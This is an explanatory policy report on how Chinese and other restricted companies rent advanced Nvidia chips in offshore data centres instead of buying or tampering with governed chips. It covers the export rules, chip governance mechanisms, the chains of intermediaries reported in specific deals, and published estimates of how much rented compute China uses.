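# Offshore cloud access as a substitute for tampering with governed AI chips

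## Governed chips, restricted buyers and the cheapest alternative

Offshore access is an arrangement in which a company that US export rules bar from buying AI chips without a licence uses chips that someone else owns in a third country. The company sends its data and programs over a network, or sends staff to the site, and a data centre in Malaysia or the Gulf runs the work. The term in US rules is remote access. The practice grew alongside the export controls that the United States has applied to the most advanced AI chips since 2022, because for most of that time the controls covered shipping chips but largely not renting them.

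In the same years, engineers and legislators have also worked on enforcing restrictions through the chip itself. A chip could, for instance, report its location or stop working when its licence lapses. A determined owner might tamper with the chip to defeat the mechanism, and much technical research aims to make that harder. How hard it needs to be depends partly on the owner's alternatives, since a company that can rent the same computing power abroad may have little reason to tamper with its chips.

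### Accelerators and the companies barred from buying them

An AI accelerator is a processor that performs many multiplications and additions in parallel, which is most of the work in running a neural network. Nvidia is the leading designer. Its H100, on sale since 2022, belongs to the Hopper generation. Two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, have followed, but the H100 is still the chip that others are usually compared with.

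A single AI chip would take far too long to train a leading model. A since-revoked US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. One H100 chip sustaining 40 per cent of its peak speed would need about 8,000 years to finish a run of that size, and 100,000 of them would need about a month. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what frontier developers use. In each short step of training, every chip handles a share of the work and then exchanges results with the others before the next step can begin. Slow connections leave chips idle, so a thousand chips spread over ten sites are less useful for training than a thousand in one hall.

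US rules restrict buyers based on ownership as well as location. A restricted actor is a company or institution that needs a US licence to obtain advanced AI chips. The main test is whether its headquarters or ultimate parent is in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China. The Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company is therefore also a restricted actor.

Washington licenses some chip sales to China. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, 150,000 of them for Tencent. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted deliveries to China of the H200, the chip at the centre of that policy. Smugglers have moved far more chips into China than licensed sellers have. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*,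 Tavenner (2026) cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into the country in 2024 and 2025.

### Measuring compute

US export rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 (989 × 16). It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, set the threshold for the top category of restricted chips at 4,800, less than a third of the H100's TPP.

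The H100-equivalent (H100e) expresses a mixed stock of chips as one number. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has a TPP of about 36,000, or 2.3 times the H100's, so a thousand B200s count as about 2,300 H100e. Both TPP and H100e measure only peak speed. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100 and so counts as exactly one H100e, although its larger and faster memory makes it better for many jobs. Neither measure accounts for how well chips connect to one another.

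### Kinds of governance mechanism

A governed chip is an accelerator with built-in hardware or firmware that restricts, reports or verifies where, by whom or how it is used. O'Gara and colleagues sort the main proposals into four classes:

- Workload reporting produces a verifiable record of what a chip has done, such as how much compute a training run consumed.
- Cluster limits use encrypted links between chips to establish which ones work together, and can cap how many may do so.
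- Location verification supplies evidence of where a chip is.
- Offline licensing lets a chip run only while it holds a valid cryptographic licence, which the issuer can decline to renew.

These proposals vary widely in how close they are to becoming products, and location verification is the closest. In its best-studied form, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, judges in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that a software-only version is feasible and relatively cheap.

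Counting operations on the chip is much further from being ready. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates the readiness of twenty mechanisms and places this one among those that still need research and development. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory traffic and power, but they were designed for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a mechanism that an adversary will attack. A purpose-built alternative would take little silicon. One design spreads 10,000 licence-checking blocks across the chip, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, for a total of at most 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Time is a greater obstacle than silicon. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use.

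### What ships, and what the law requires

The nearest thing to a governance mechanism in commercial use at the end of 2026 is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service that Nvidia introduced in 2025. Sign-up was optional at first. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the service, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The company says the service already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. It has not disclosed any penalty for clouds that don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

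Fleet Intelligence only partly fits the definition of a governance mechanism. The operator installs a small program on its servers, and the program sends readings to a service that Nvidia runs. Nvidia describes the program as read-only, so it cannot switch a chip off or limit what the chip does. Only attestation relies on the chip itself. The processor signs a measurement of its firmware, and Nvidia's service compares the result with the expected value. Attestation works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin but not on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* quotes Nvidia's statement that its chips have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. A cooperative cloud can use the service to show that its chips are where they should be, but a smuggler has no reason to install the program.

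The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would create a general legal duty for chipmakers to track the location of advanced processors and notify the government if they suspected that any had reached prohibited users. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* tracker. By early December lawmakers were trying to attach the bill to the annual defence act, and Lau and colleagues describe revised wording in circulation. On 4 December The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) still described it as a bill before Congress.

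Even if the Act passes, it may not put a mechanism in any chip for some years. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical post by a writer who claims no legal expertise, quotes the committee's definition of a "chip security mechanism". The definition covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, and expressly includes periodic on-site audits. The Commerce Department could therefore meet the first requirement, due within a year of enactment, by sending inspectors. Stronger mechanisms would wait for an assessment that could take two years, after which the department would have up to two more years to require them if it chose to.

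Industry and legislators also disagree about whether tracking would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). His account is second-hand and Nvidia put nothing in writing, but it agrees with the IAPS finding. Nvidia also now requires location checks from its foreign customers, which makes it hard for the company to argue that such checks are impossible.

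### The benchmark argument

A restricted actor that wants a fixed amount of computing, say 10,000 H100e for a year, can rent the chips offshore. It can also look for chips that carry no governance mechanism, from smugglers or, where Washington allows, under licence, or buy accelerators of Chinese design. Finally, it can acquire governed chips and tamper with them, in which case it pays for the chips plus the cost-to-break, which is a one-time cost of developing the break and a further cost for each chip. If the actor cares only about obtaining the compute, it will choose the route with the lowest total cost.

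The benchmark route is the cheapest way to get computing power without tampering. Tampering is worthwhile for an attacker only if buying the chips and breaking their protections costs less in total than the benchmark route. Once it costs more, the attacker will use the benchmark route instead, and hardening the chip further won't change that choice.

In an invented example, renting costs $100 million, and acquiring and running the governed chips costs $70 million before any tampering. If tampering costs $20 million, the attacker tampers and saves $10 million. If it costs $40 million or $400 million, the attacker rents, so whatever the chip's designers spent to raise the cost of tampering from $40 million to $400 million added no protection against this attacker.

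Much of the technical literature sets a higher security standard. O'Gara and colleagues want protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states. Ansari would accept chips that reliably show signs of tampering, an approach modeled on nuclear inspections, but is writing about treaty verification between states. The benchmark argument is compatible with both positions because it applies only to attackers who want compute and can get it another way. A government that needs trustworthy evidence about a rival's chips benefits from tamper resistance even if compute is easy to rent. The argument is stronger for export controls. Ansari observes that these controls depend on keeping restricted parties from using equivalent compute in the cloud, but don't themselves provide a way to do so.

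How much tamper resistance a chip needs also depends on policy. In November 2026, BIS issued a rule that, among other things, requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. If the rule makes offshore access scarcer or more expensive, chips will need more resistance, and a mechanism that was strong enough a month earlier may no longer be. Successful restrictions on renting therefore increase the need for tamper-resistant chips.

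### Three assumptions

The argument holds only if the routes yield equally useful compute. Two clusters with the same H100e total can differ greatly in usefulness, because a training run needs fast links among all its chips, and an actor that rents small lots from several hosts does not get them. A rented machine also does not meet the needs of a laboratory that must keep its work off outside networks, or of an engineer who wants to study the chip's design.

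It also assumes that enough offshore capacity is available to rent. Once a restricted actor has rented all the suitable capacity it can find, the benchmark for its next thousand chips becomes the next cheapest route. That route may cost far more, so tamper resistance matters again for those additional chips. A developer that needs 2,000 H100e may therefore face a different benchmark from one that needs 200,000 in the same market.

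Renting also exposes the attacker to the cloud provider. Providers already record which chips a customer uses, for how many hours and in what arrangement, at least for billing, and they can close the account. Nvidia has begun to ask its cloud customers for assurances that restricted companies will not use its chips remotely, according to a CNBC report that World Journal relays in *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. A company that trains a commercial chatbot may treat this exposure as an ordinary business risk and budget for it. A weapons laboratory may refuse to rent at any price, in which case the price of offshore access is no guide to what it would spend on tampering.

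## How restricted companies arrange offshore access

A restricted actor that rents compute abroad rarely deals with Nvidia, and sometimes does not deal directly with the chips' owner either. A server vendor, a data-centre owner, a cloud operator and an intermediary can all stand between the actor and Nvidia. Ownership of the chips passes from the chip maker to the vendor and then to the operator, who normally keeps them. After that, companies trade only the right to use the machines for a period. Until November 2026, the legality of the arrangement rested largely on this difference between owning the chips and renting them.

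Rentals are also harder for outsiders to trace than hardware sales. Sales produce purchase agreements and customs entries, and listed companies announce the larger deals. A rental contract between two private firms may leave no public record, so most of what is publicly known about the final users comes from journalists' unnamed sources.

### From chip maker to final user

The chain is unusually visible in the case of Datasection, a data-analytics company that moved into renting out AI chips, because its shares trade in Tokyo and it publishes its results. Nvidia's chips reach it inside finished servers. Lee and Chen, in *Inventec wins Datasection server deal to supply first B300 AI supercluster*, report that the Taiwanese manufacturer Inventec agreed to sell Datasection 1,250 servers holding 10,000 B300s, a later Blackwell chip, for a cluster in Sydney. The servers go into a building owned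 by DigiCo, a property trust. As the cloud operator, Datasection manages the servers with its own software and sells computing time on them.

Datasection's direct customer is an intermediary, the Tokyo firm NauNau Japan. According to w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* (2026), Datasection's financial results attribute 30.5 billion of its 33.6 billion yen in revenue for the year to March 2026 to NauNau Japan. Datasection describes the end customer as one of the world's largest cloud providers but does not name it, citing confidentiality.

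The customer is Tencent, according to people familiar with the matter cited in a Financial Times passage quoted by Wccftech. They say Tencent holds contracts worth more than $1.2 billion for much of a first batch of 15,000 Blackwell chips. Barron's gave a similar account, also from an unnamed person. Datasection's chief executive responded, "I don't say yes; I don't say no," according to Asianet Newsable. The filings trace the arrangement only as far as NauNau Japan, and the link to Tencent relies on people whom no outlet has identified.

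| Role | Company | Claim on the chips | Signs with | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Nvidia | Owns them until sale | Server vendor | Public announcements |
| Server vendor | Inventec | Owns them until it delivers the servers | Datasection | Announced purchase agreement |
| Data-centre owner | DigiCo | None; owns the building | Datasection | Company sources in the Australian press |
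| Cloud operator | Datasection | Owns the servers | Vendor, building owner, intermediary | Financial results and announcements |
| Intermediary | NauNau Japan | Buys use of them | Datasection and, presumably, the end customer | Financial results |
| Final user | Reportedly Tencent | Uses them remotely | Presumably the intermediary | Unnamed sources |

Not every chain has all six members. A large cloud company may own its buildings, and many tenants sign with the operator directly. The operator may also have an owner behind it. In January 2025 Adam Ooi, a director of a Malaysian family office, put $5 million into a fund that buys AI servers to lease out. The fund's manager secured customers in China, Singapore and Indonesia before buying hundreds of Nvidia servers for a data centre in Malaysia. Ooi described this on the record to the Wall Street Journal, in a June 2025 report that Mint republished.

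The owner of the building may know least about the final user, since it sells space, power and cooling. In July 2025 Bloomberg's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan* (2025) reported, from unnamed people, that the US company Oracle would lease whole data centres on the Indonesian island of Batam from an operator called DayOne. Oracle's cloud customers would have no contract with DayOne. (DayOne's own largest customer is ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, so some building owners do know that a restricted actor is on the premises.)

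At least two contracts usually separate Nvidia from the final user, and Nvidia mainly checks the companies that buy or host its hardware. Those companies rarely name their Chinese clients, and the clients keep their distance even where the rules permit the arrangement, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*. But companies that don't name their clients may still know who they are. Datasection knows its end customer well enough to describe its size. In an Indonesian deal the server vendor found the Chinese tenant, and in a Malaysian one the data centre advised its Chinese customer on which company should sign. The November 2026 rule is relevant because it covers access through an intermediary. Under the rule, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, exporters are expected to keep records of a data centre's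 checks on who owns its customers.

### Renting from an established cloud company

In the most direct arrangement, the restricted company signs a contract with a cloud company that has already bought chips for its general business and operates them itself. No one needs to order hardware for the customer or set up a separate company.

The Information reported, well before the November 2026 rule, that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure were offering Chinese companies, including AI start-ups, the use of Nvidia servers in data centres outside China. Many smaller providers in the United States, Europe and Asia offered the same service. The report establishes that the offer existed, but it is weaker evidence of how much compute Chinese customers used. A start-up that rents a few dozen chips to test a product uses far less than a laboratory that trains a leading model.

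The better evidence on large training runs concerns regional operators. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips* relays a Financial Times report that the two companies increasingly train their most advanced language models in South-East Asian data centres leased from non-Chinese operators. Operators in Singapore told the newspaper that Chinese demand had grown since April 2025. That month, the US government stopped sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls. Soon afterwards, it withdrew a planned rule that would have restricted overseas leasing.

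US and regional providers offer similar machines but face different pressures. An American cloud company answers to US regulators for all its operations, and in May 2025 the Commerce Department warned US firms to take steps to prevent customers from using American chips to train Chinese models. An operator in Johor or Jakarta was less exposed to that pressure, although it still relied on Nvidia and its server vendors for future deliveries.

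### A cluster bought for one tenant

General-purpose clouds divide their chips among many customers, so a developer that wants several thousand connected chips for a year or more may do better with an operator that orders a cluster for it. The operator owns the hardware, and the tenant's long lease gives the operator and its lenders some confidence that the purchase will pay for itself. Datasection is one such operator. Tencent has most of Datasection's first batch of chips for three years, with optional extensions, according to Benzinga's summary of the Financial Times report.

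The Wall Street Journal investigated a smaller deal in Indonesia and traced the chips from California to Jakarta, as summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, an American company that builds AI servers. Aivres sold 32 racks to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company, for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, which makes 2,304 in all, or around 5,300 H100e. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care, rented access to them.

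People familiar with the deal told the Journal that Aivres found INF Tech as a customer for Indosat, and that Indosat bought the racks only after the rental contract was signed. On this account, the vendor, the operator and the tenant all knew one another before any hardware reached Jakarta. Representatives of Fudan University in Shanghai, where INF Tech's founder heads an AI institute, reportedly attended the negotiations, but only INF Tech signed as the tenant.

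The companies' own statements fit that account but do not confirm all of it. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said American and Chinese customers face the same rules and Indosat will serve any that meet them. INF Tech said it does no research with military applications and complies with US export controls. Nvidia said its compliance team had evaluated and cleared its partners before they received shipments. The deal was slow. Fudzilla dates the sale of the racks to mid-2024, and they were in place in Jakarta only by October 2025, so a tenant that uses this arrangement may have to plan more than a year ahead.

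ByteDance's plan with Aolani Cloud is the same arrangement on a much larger scale. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the plan involves about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, with roughly 36,000 B200s, equivalent to some 83,000 H100s. The hardware would probably cost more than $2.5 billion. Aivres would again supply the servers, and Aolani would formally own and operate them, as Tom's Hardware notes. ByteDance wants to use the cluster for research and development outside China and to serve customers worldwide.

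A group of investors that includes K3 Ventures, a Singaporean venture-capital firm, set up Aolani in late 2023 with a holding company in the Cayman Islands. It has leased H100 servers in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025. Aolani says it follows all applicable export rules and that its customers neither own the chips nor have any claim over them. Nvidia did not object to the plan, and a spokesman said the export rules allow clouds outside controlled countries "by design".

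Aolani and Nvidia made those statements on the record, but the size and price of the cluster come from the Journal's unnamed sources. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard. Aolani said it was then operating about $100 million of hardware, The Standard also reports, so the purchase would have been about 25 times as large as everything the company already ran. A firm of that size could hardly pay for it from its own resources, so the purchase would depend heavily on outside finance and the tenant's commitment to pay.

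Later figures leave it unclear how much of the plan Aolani has carried out. In a September press release, Aolani (2026) announced that 22,000 Blackwell Ultra chips in Malaysia and the Philippines would bring its total deployment to more than 48,000 in early 2027. Its other deployments would then total roughly 26,000 chips, fewer than the 36,000 B200s in the reported ByteDance cluster alone. The plan may have been scaled back or delayed, or the company may count its chips differently.

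The same release presents the new chips as part of a collaboration with Nvidia that will "unlock financing", and mentions a revenue-sharing and credit-support model. If Nvidia shares the revenue or supports the credit, it keeps a financial interest in how fully the operator rents out its machines long after selling the chips.

Aivres supplied, or was to supply, both the Indonesian and the Malaysian cluster, and its wider trade suggests that these were not isolated deals. According to Asia Times, the New York Times reported in September 2026 that Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to South-East Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. More than $3 billion of that was computers with Blackwell chips, and the New York Times found that the servers were ultimately used for Chinese customers, including ByteDance and Alibaba. Asia Times calls Aivres a subsidiary of Inspur,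 a Chinese server maker on the US government's trade blacklist. Tom's Hardware notes claims that Inspur owns part of Aivres, and says that Aivres does not disclose its ownership.

### A foreign subsidiary as the contracting party

In a third arrangement, the restricted company's new or existing subsidiary abroad signs the lease. The subsidiary may rent from any kind of operator, so this arrangement can be combined with either of the previous two. A local subsidiary can make payment and administration easier, as it would for any multinational. It can also give its own name, rather than the parent's, to a supplier that asks who the customer is.

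In the best-documented example, an unnamed Chinese AI developer rented about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre in early 2025, according to the same Wall Street Journal report that quotes Ooi. If each server held eight chips, which is common and matches Datasection's Sydney order, the cluster had about 2,400 chips.

The developer had used the same data centre in July 2024 through a subsidiary in Singapore. Late that year, as Nvidia and its vendors began to audit end users more strictly, the data centre asked the developer to work through a Malaysian company instead. Both thought a Malaysian customer might attract less scrutiny. The developer then registered a company in Kuala Lumpur.

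A corporate registry document lists that company's three directors, all Malaysian citizens, and its parent, an offshore holding company. People involved in the work provided the reasons for the switch and the details of the training run. The change of signatory did not affect the developer's status under US rules, which depends on its ultimate parent. But it made that parent harder to identify for anyone further up the chain who saw only the name on the lease. The data centre, however, had dealt with the developer before and had suggested the change.

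Malaysia's trade ministry responded that it was checking whether anyone had broken domestic law, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports* (2025). It said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods in Malaysia and that data centres were "free to make their own commercial decisions", but that circumventing export controls was illegal. A month later, Malaysia began requiring permits to send high-performance US chips on to other countries. The requirement addressed smuggling but did not restrict the rental of chips that stay in Malaysia.

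Alibaba has used a more elaborate structure, according to documents that Bloomberg reviewed and The Next Web describes. It reaches Nvidia chips in Malaysia through Megaspeed, a Singaporean company under US investigation for possibly diverting chips. The two deal through a Singaporean shell company rather than contracting directly. A Cayman Islands entity that Alibaba ultimately owns controls the shell. Because this account rests on documents, it is better supported than most descriptions of how a large Chinese company rents computing power abroad, although Alibaba and Megaspeed have not confirmed it.

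### The company's own data centre abroad

Large Chinese technology companies also run their own data centres outside China. Grey reports in *Tencent Cloud launches Osaka Cloud Region and third data center in Japan* that Tencent Cloud has two sites in Tokyo and one in Osaka. Fortune (2026) lists ByteDance and Alibaba Cloud among the companies adding capacity in Jakarta. By August 2026 Chinese cloud companies and data-centre operators were expanding across Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, according to Caixin Global's *China Tech Firms Drive AI Data Center Boom in Southeast Asia* (2026).

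A restricted company that owns a data centre abroad still has to obtain chips for it. The export restrictions follow the buyer's ultimate parent, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), so a sale to Tencent's subsidiary in Osaka needs a licence just as a sale to Tencent in China would. Without a licence, the company can fill the data centre with ordinary servers, AI chips too weak to fall under the controls, Chinese accelerators, or chips it bought before the controls applied. It could also let space to a non-Chinese operator that owns advanced chips and rent the chips from that operator, under a lease like those described above.

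Some Chinese data-centre firms have other Chinese companies as customers. Zdata, whose clients include Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, was seeking about $500 million in private loans for a project in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Chinese Data Center Firm Zdata Seeks $500 Million Private Loan* (2025). None of these reports establishes which chips are in the buildings or who owns them. The data centres themselves are well documented, often in the companies' own announcements, but there is much less evidence for this form as a route to advanced chips than for the other three.

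### Moving the data

A company that trains a model abroad has to get its training data to the cluster. The Chinese developer in the Malaysian case sent 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips with four engineers, who flew from Beijing in early March 2025 with 15 hard drives each in their suitcases. The previous year's drives had all travelled in one piece of luggage, but the engineers split up this set to avoid suspicion at Malaysian customs.

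The engineers chose drives because they estimated that an internet transfer could take months. Sending 80 terabytes takes 74 days at a steady 100 megabits per second, a good household connection, and just over a week at one gigabit per second. Their estimate implies a usable cross-border speed of around 100 megabits per second or less. A company with its own high-capacity line out of China would have had less reason to fly the data out.

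Almost all the difficulty of transport is in getting the training data offshore, because a trained model is small compared with the data used to train it. The engineers went home with several hundred gigabytes of results, including the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its output. Five hundred gigabytes would cross the same 100-megabit connection in about 11 hours.

Chinese data restrictions also limit offshore training. Private user data may not leave the country, according to the Financial Times report on Alibaba and ByteDance. A company can develop its base model abroad using other data, but it must do any later training on Chinese users' data in China. A developer with ample rented capacity in Malaysia therefore still needs some training compute at home.

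### Preparing the run and staffing it

Before they travelled, the developer's engineers spent more than eight weeks in China refining the data sets and adjusting the training program, because they knew that major changes would be hard to make once the data had left. A laboratory with a cluster on site can correct a fault in the data and restart the run. For a developer training offshore, the same correction may require another slow transfer or another flight if the missing material is on a disk in Beijing, while the lease on 300 servers continues.

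The trip was also needed to connect the drives and load the data into the servers. Once the data is in place, engineers can run most of the work over a network, and the cloud operator's technicians can replace failed parts. Companies renting abroad therefore need to send staff mainly when they move data this way.

ByteDance faces fewer of these difficulties. It earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China and has sizeable AI teams in Singapore, San Jose and Seattle. Engineers in Singapore can use a Malaysian cluster much as they would any other cloud, and data the company has gathered abroad does not need to be moved out of China. The developer behind the 80-terabyte flight had a smaller presence overseas, so its willingness to accept that inconvenience is weak evidence of how the largest renters usually work.

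### Distance in training and in serving users

The distance between China and the cluster hardly affects the speed of training, because the constant exchange of results among the chips stays inside one building. Only commands, progress reports and occasional copies of the model need to travel to the engineers. Beijing is about 4,350 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, and light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a signal needs at least 43 milliseconds to go there and back. Real cables take longer routes, which adds to the delay, but an engineer typing a command will barely notice it.

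Offshore training suits self-contained runs. Splitting one run between a cluster in Malaysia and another in China would be slow, because the two groups of chips would have to exchange large volumes of data and wait at each exchange. The data would travel over the same cross-border link that was so slow that flying 80 terabytes was quicker than sending them.

Serving a finished model means answering users' requests as they arrive, for as long as the product exists. An extra 50 or 100 milliseconds of network delay matters little for a chatbot that takes several seconds to write a reply, but it matters more for live speech and for products that call a model several times before showing a result. Chinese users' requests may also contain private data that has to stay in China.

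The companies appear to divide the work between offshore and domestic chips. According to the Financial Times, Chinese developers train models abroad on Nvidia chips, then run them in China for domestic users on chips from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers. ByteDance's customers in South-East Asia are closer to a data centre in Malaysia than to one in China, so the company can use the same rented cluster to develop its models and serve those customers.

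## How much compute the offshore route supplies, and where

The clusters described so far range from about 2,300 chips in Jakarta to a planned 36,000 in Malaysia. No public source lists every cluster that Chinese companies rent, and cloud companies don't publish how many of their chips serve Chinese customers. A US agency was still mapping the rentals in August 2026 (Stanciuc 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). Analysts have therefore had to estimate the total, and their central figures for 2026 range from about 0.7 to 1.2 million H100e. They differ more over its share of all the compute China can use, with estimates from a fifth to more than a third.

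### Two counts in April

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, has two parts by different writers. In the first, Aqib Zakaria adds up legal imports, smuggled chips, Chinese-made chips and chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely. He estimates a total of 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

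Remote access was the largest of the four sources, with a median of 1,026,000 H100e and a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Chinese-made chips came second at about 904,000. Zakaria calls the remote figure "the mother of all uncertainties". He estimated it with a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value from a plausible range for each uncertain quantity, adds them up, and repeats this many times to show how the total varies.

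Some of Zakaria's ranges are narrow because reporters have established the number of chips, as with INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta. His widest range is for a ByteDance cluster that Oracle hosts in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. For data centres in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, he relied on tender documents and other reports, then applied a multiplier to account for undiscovered rentals. The multiplier is a judgement that outsiders cannot check while the providers keep their customer lists private. Zakaria asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their compute serves firms based in China, and none would tell him.

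In the second part, which ChinaTalk published a day later, Nick Corvino estimated how much computing Chinese AI services and developers need. He put answering users' requests at 237,000 H100e running around the clock, or about 431,000 on his central assumption that deployed chips are busy about 55 per cent of the time. For training, he took the 2.8 million chip-hours that the Chinese developer DeepSeek disclosed for one model, raised the figure by half for likely under-reporting, and scaled it up to the whole industry. This added 128,000 H100e, for a minimum of roughly 558,000. He then assumed that only 20 per cent of all the chips China has acquired are at work at any moment, and so also arrived at a total of 2.8 million H100e.

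The last step probably counts idle time twice, because Corvino's figure of 558,000 H100e already allows for idle chips. His own figures put the amount running at an average moment at about 271,000 H100e, with 237,000 for serving users and 34,000 for training spread over the year. Dividing that by 20 per cent gives 1.4 million, half his published total. Even without this correction, his total rises from 1.9 to 5.6 million as the assumed share of working chips falls from 30 to 10 per cent. The match between the two April totals is therefore weak corroboration. Corvino also gives no separate figure for rented chips, because his method measures work wherever it runs.

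### Estimates from May to November

King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a lower bound of about 670,000 H100e and an upper bound of about 9 million. The lower bound is what journalists and companies have reported Chinese firms to be renting. The upper bound starts from the 20 million H100e that the leading US chip designers sold from 2022 to the end of 2025. King subtracted sales to China and to buyers that don't rent out chips, which left 16 million, and then the capacity that US frontier laboratories use, which left 11 million. She then sorted the remaining buyers further, which reduced the figure to about 9 million.

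That upper bound counts what anyone could rent, so it is a poor measure of how much Chinese companies have rented. King thinks the true figure is probably near 670,000 if the press reports are accurate. But her lower bound includes only reported deals, and small rentals at general-purpose clouds are the least likely to become public.

In October the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put China's remote access to compute at 1.0 million H100e in 2026 and forecast a rise to 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews, a Russian technology site relaying the South China Morning Post. Over the same period China's total would grow from 4.6 to 8.8 million H100e, with rented chips supplying more than two-fifths of the growth. The Institute also forecast that US-designed chips would make up about 65 per cent of the 2027 total, or 5.7 million H100e, and roughly half of those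 would be rented.

UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*, relaying Deutsche Welle, reports that, by the Institute's figures, remote access would provide about 24 per cent of China's compute at the end of 2026 and 31 per cent a year later. The later share fits the quantities, since 2.8 million is 32 per cent of 8.8 million, but the earlier one fits less well, since 1.0 million is 22 per cent of 4.6 million. The 4.6 million may be for October and the 24 per cent for December.

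The most recent estimate comes from ChinaTalk, which replaced its April figures with a new model in November. It now estimates that China gets roughly a fifth of its compute through remote access. For compute suitable for training the most advanced models, the share is a third, or about 1.2 million H100 equivalents. ChinaTalk describes these numbers as illustrative.

| Estimate | Date (2026) | Method | Rented compute (H100e) | Share of China's total | Uncertainty |
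|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, supply side | April | Adds up chips from each source; simulates rentals | 1.03 million | More than a third | 0.6 to 1.8 million rented |
| ChinaTalk, demand side | April | Infers chips from the work they do | No separate figure | No separate figure | 1.9 to 5.6 million in total |
| King | May | Adds up reported deals; subtracts other users from global sales | About 0.67 million if reports are accurate | No single figure | Upper bound of 9 million |
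| Institute for Progress, via ServerNews and UA.News | October | Combines domestic chips, imports, smuggling and cloud access | 1.0 million, rising to 2.8 million at the end of 2027 | 24%, rising to 31% | No range in the press accounts |
| ChinaTalk, new model | November | Models China's whole supply, then large clusters separately | About 1.2 million | About a fifth; a third of frontier-usable compute | Described as illustrative |

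### Why the shares differ

The estimates differ mainly in China's total compute, not in the rented part. If 1.2 million H100e is a fifth of the total, the total is about 6 million. ChinaTalk put the total at 2.8 million in April, and the Institute put it at 4.6 million in October. Estimates of rented compute hardly changed over those months. ChinaTalk's estimate of the rented share fell from more than a third to a fifth even though its figure for rented chips rose slightly, so the fall is not evidence that Chinese companies were leaving offshore data centres.

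The totals depend on when the count ends and which chips it includes. Some of Zakaria's shipment figures for Chinese chipmakers stop in mid-2025. In 2026 Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. These cards are normally used for gaming and design, and their performance falls just below the limits in the export rules. Counting them raises the total and lowers the rented share. Replacing Zakaria's smuggling figure with the median of 660,000 H100e in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) would also lower his rented share, from 36 to 34 per cent.

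H100e is also based on peak speed, which favours some chips over others. China bought almost 1.5 million H20s while the chip was legal, but they count as only about 224,000 H100e because Nvidia had cut their peak speed. The H20 still has fast, ample memory, and Zakaria considers it arguably better than an H100 at answering users' requests. Rented clusters contain many Blackwell chips, which score highly in H100e. Renting therefore probably supplies a smaller share of China's capacity to serve users than of its total H100e.

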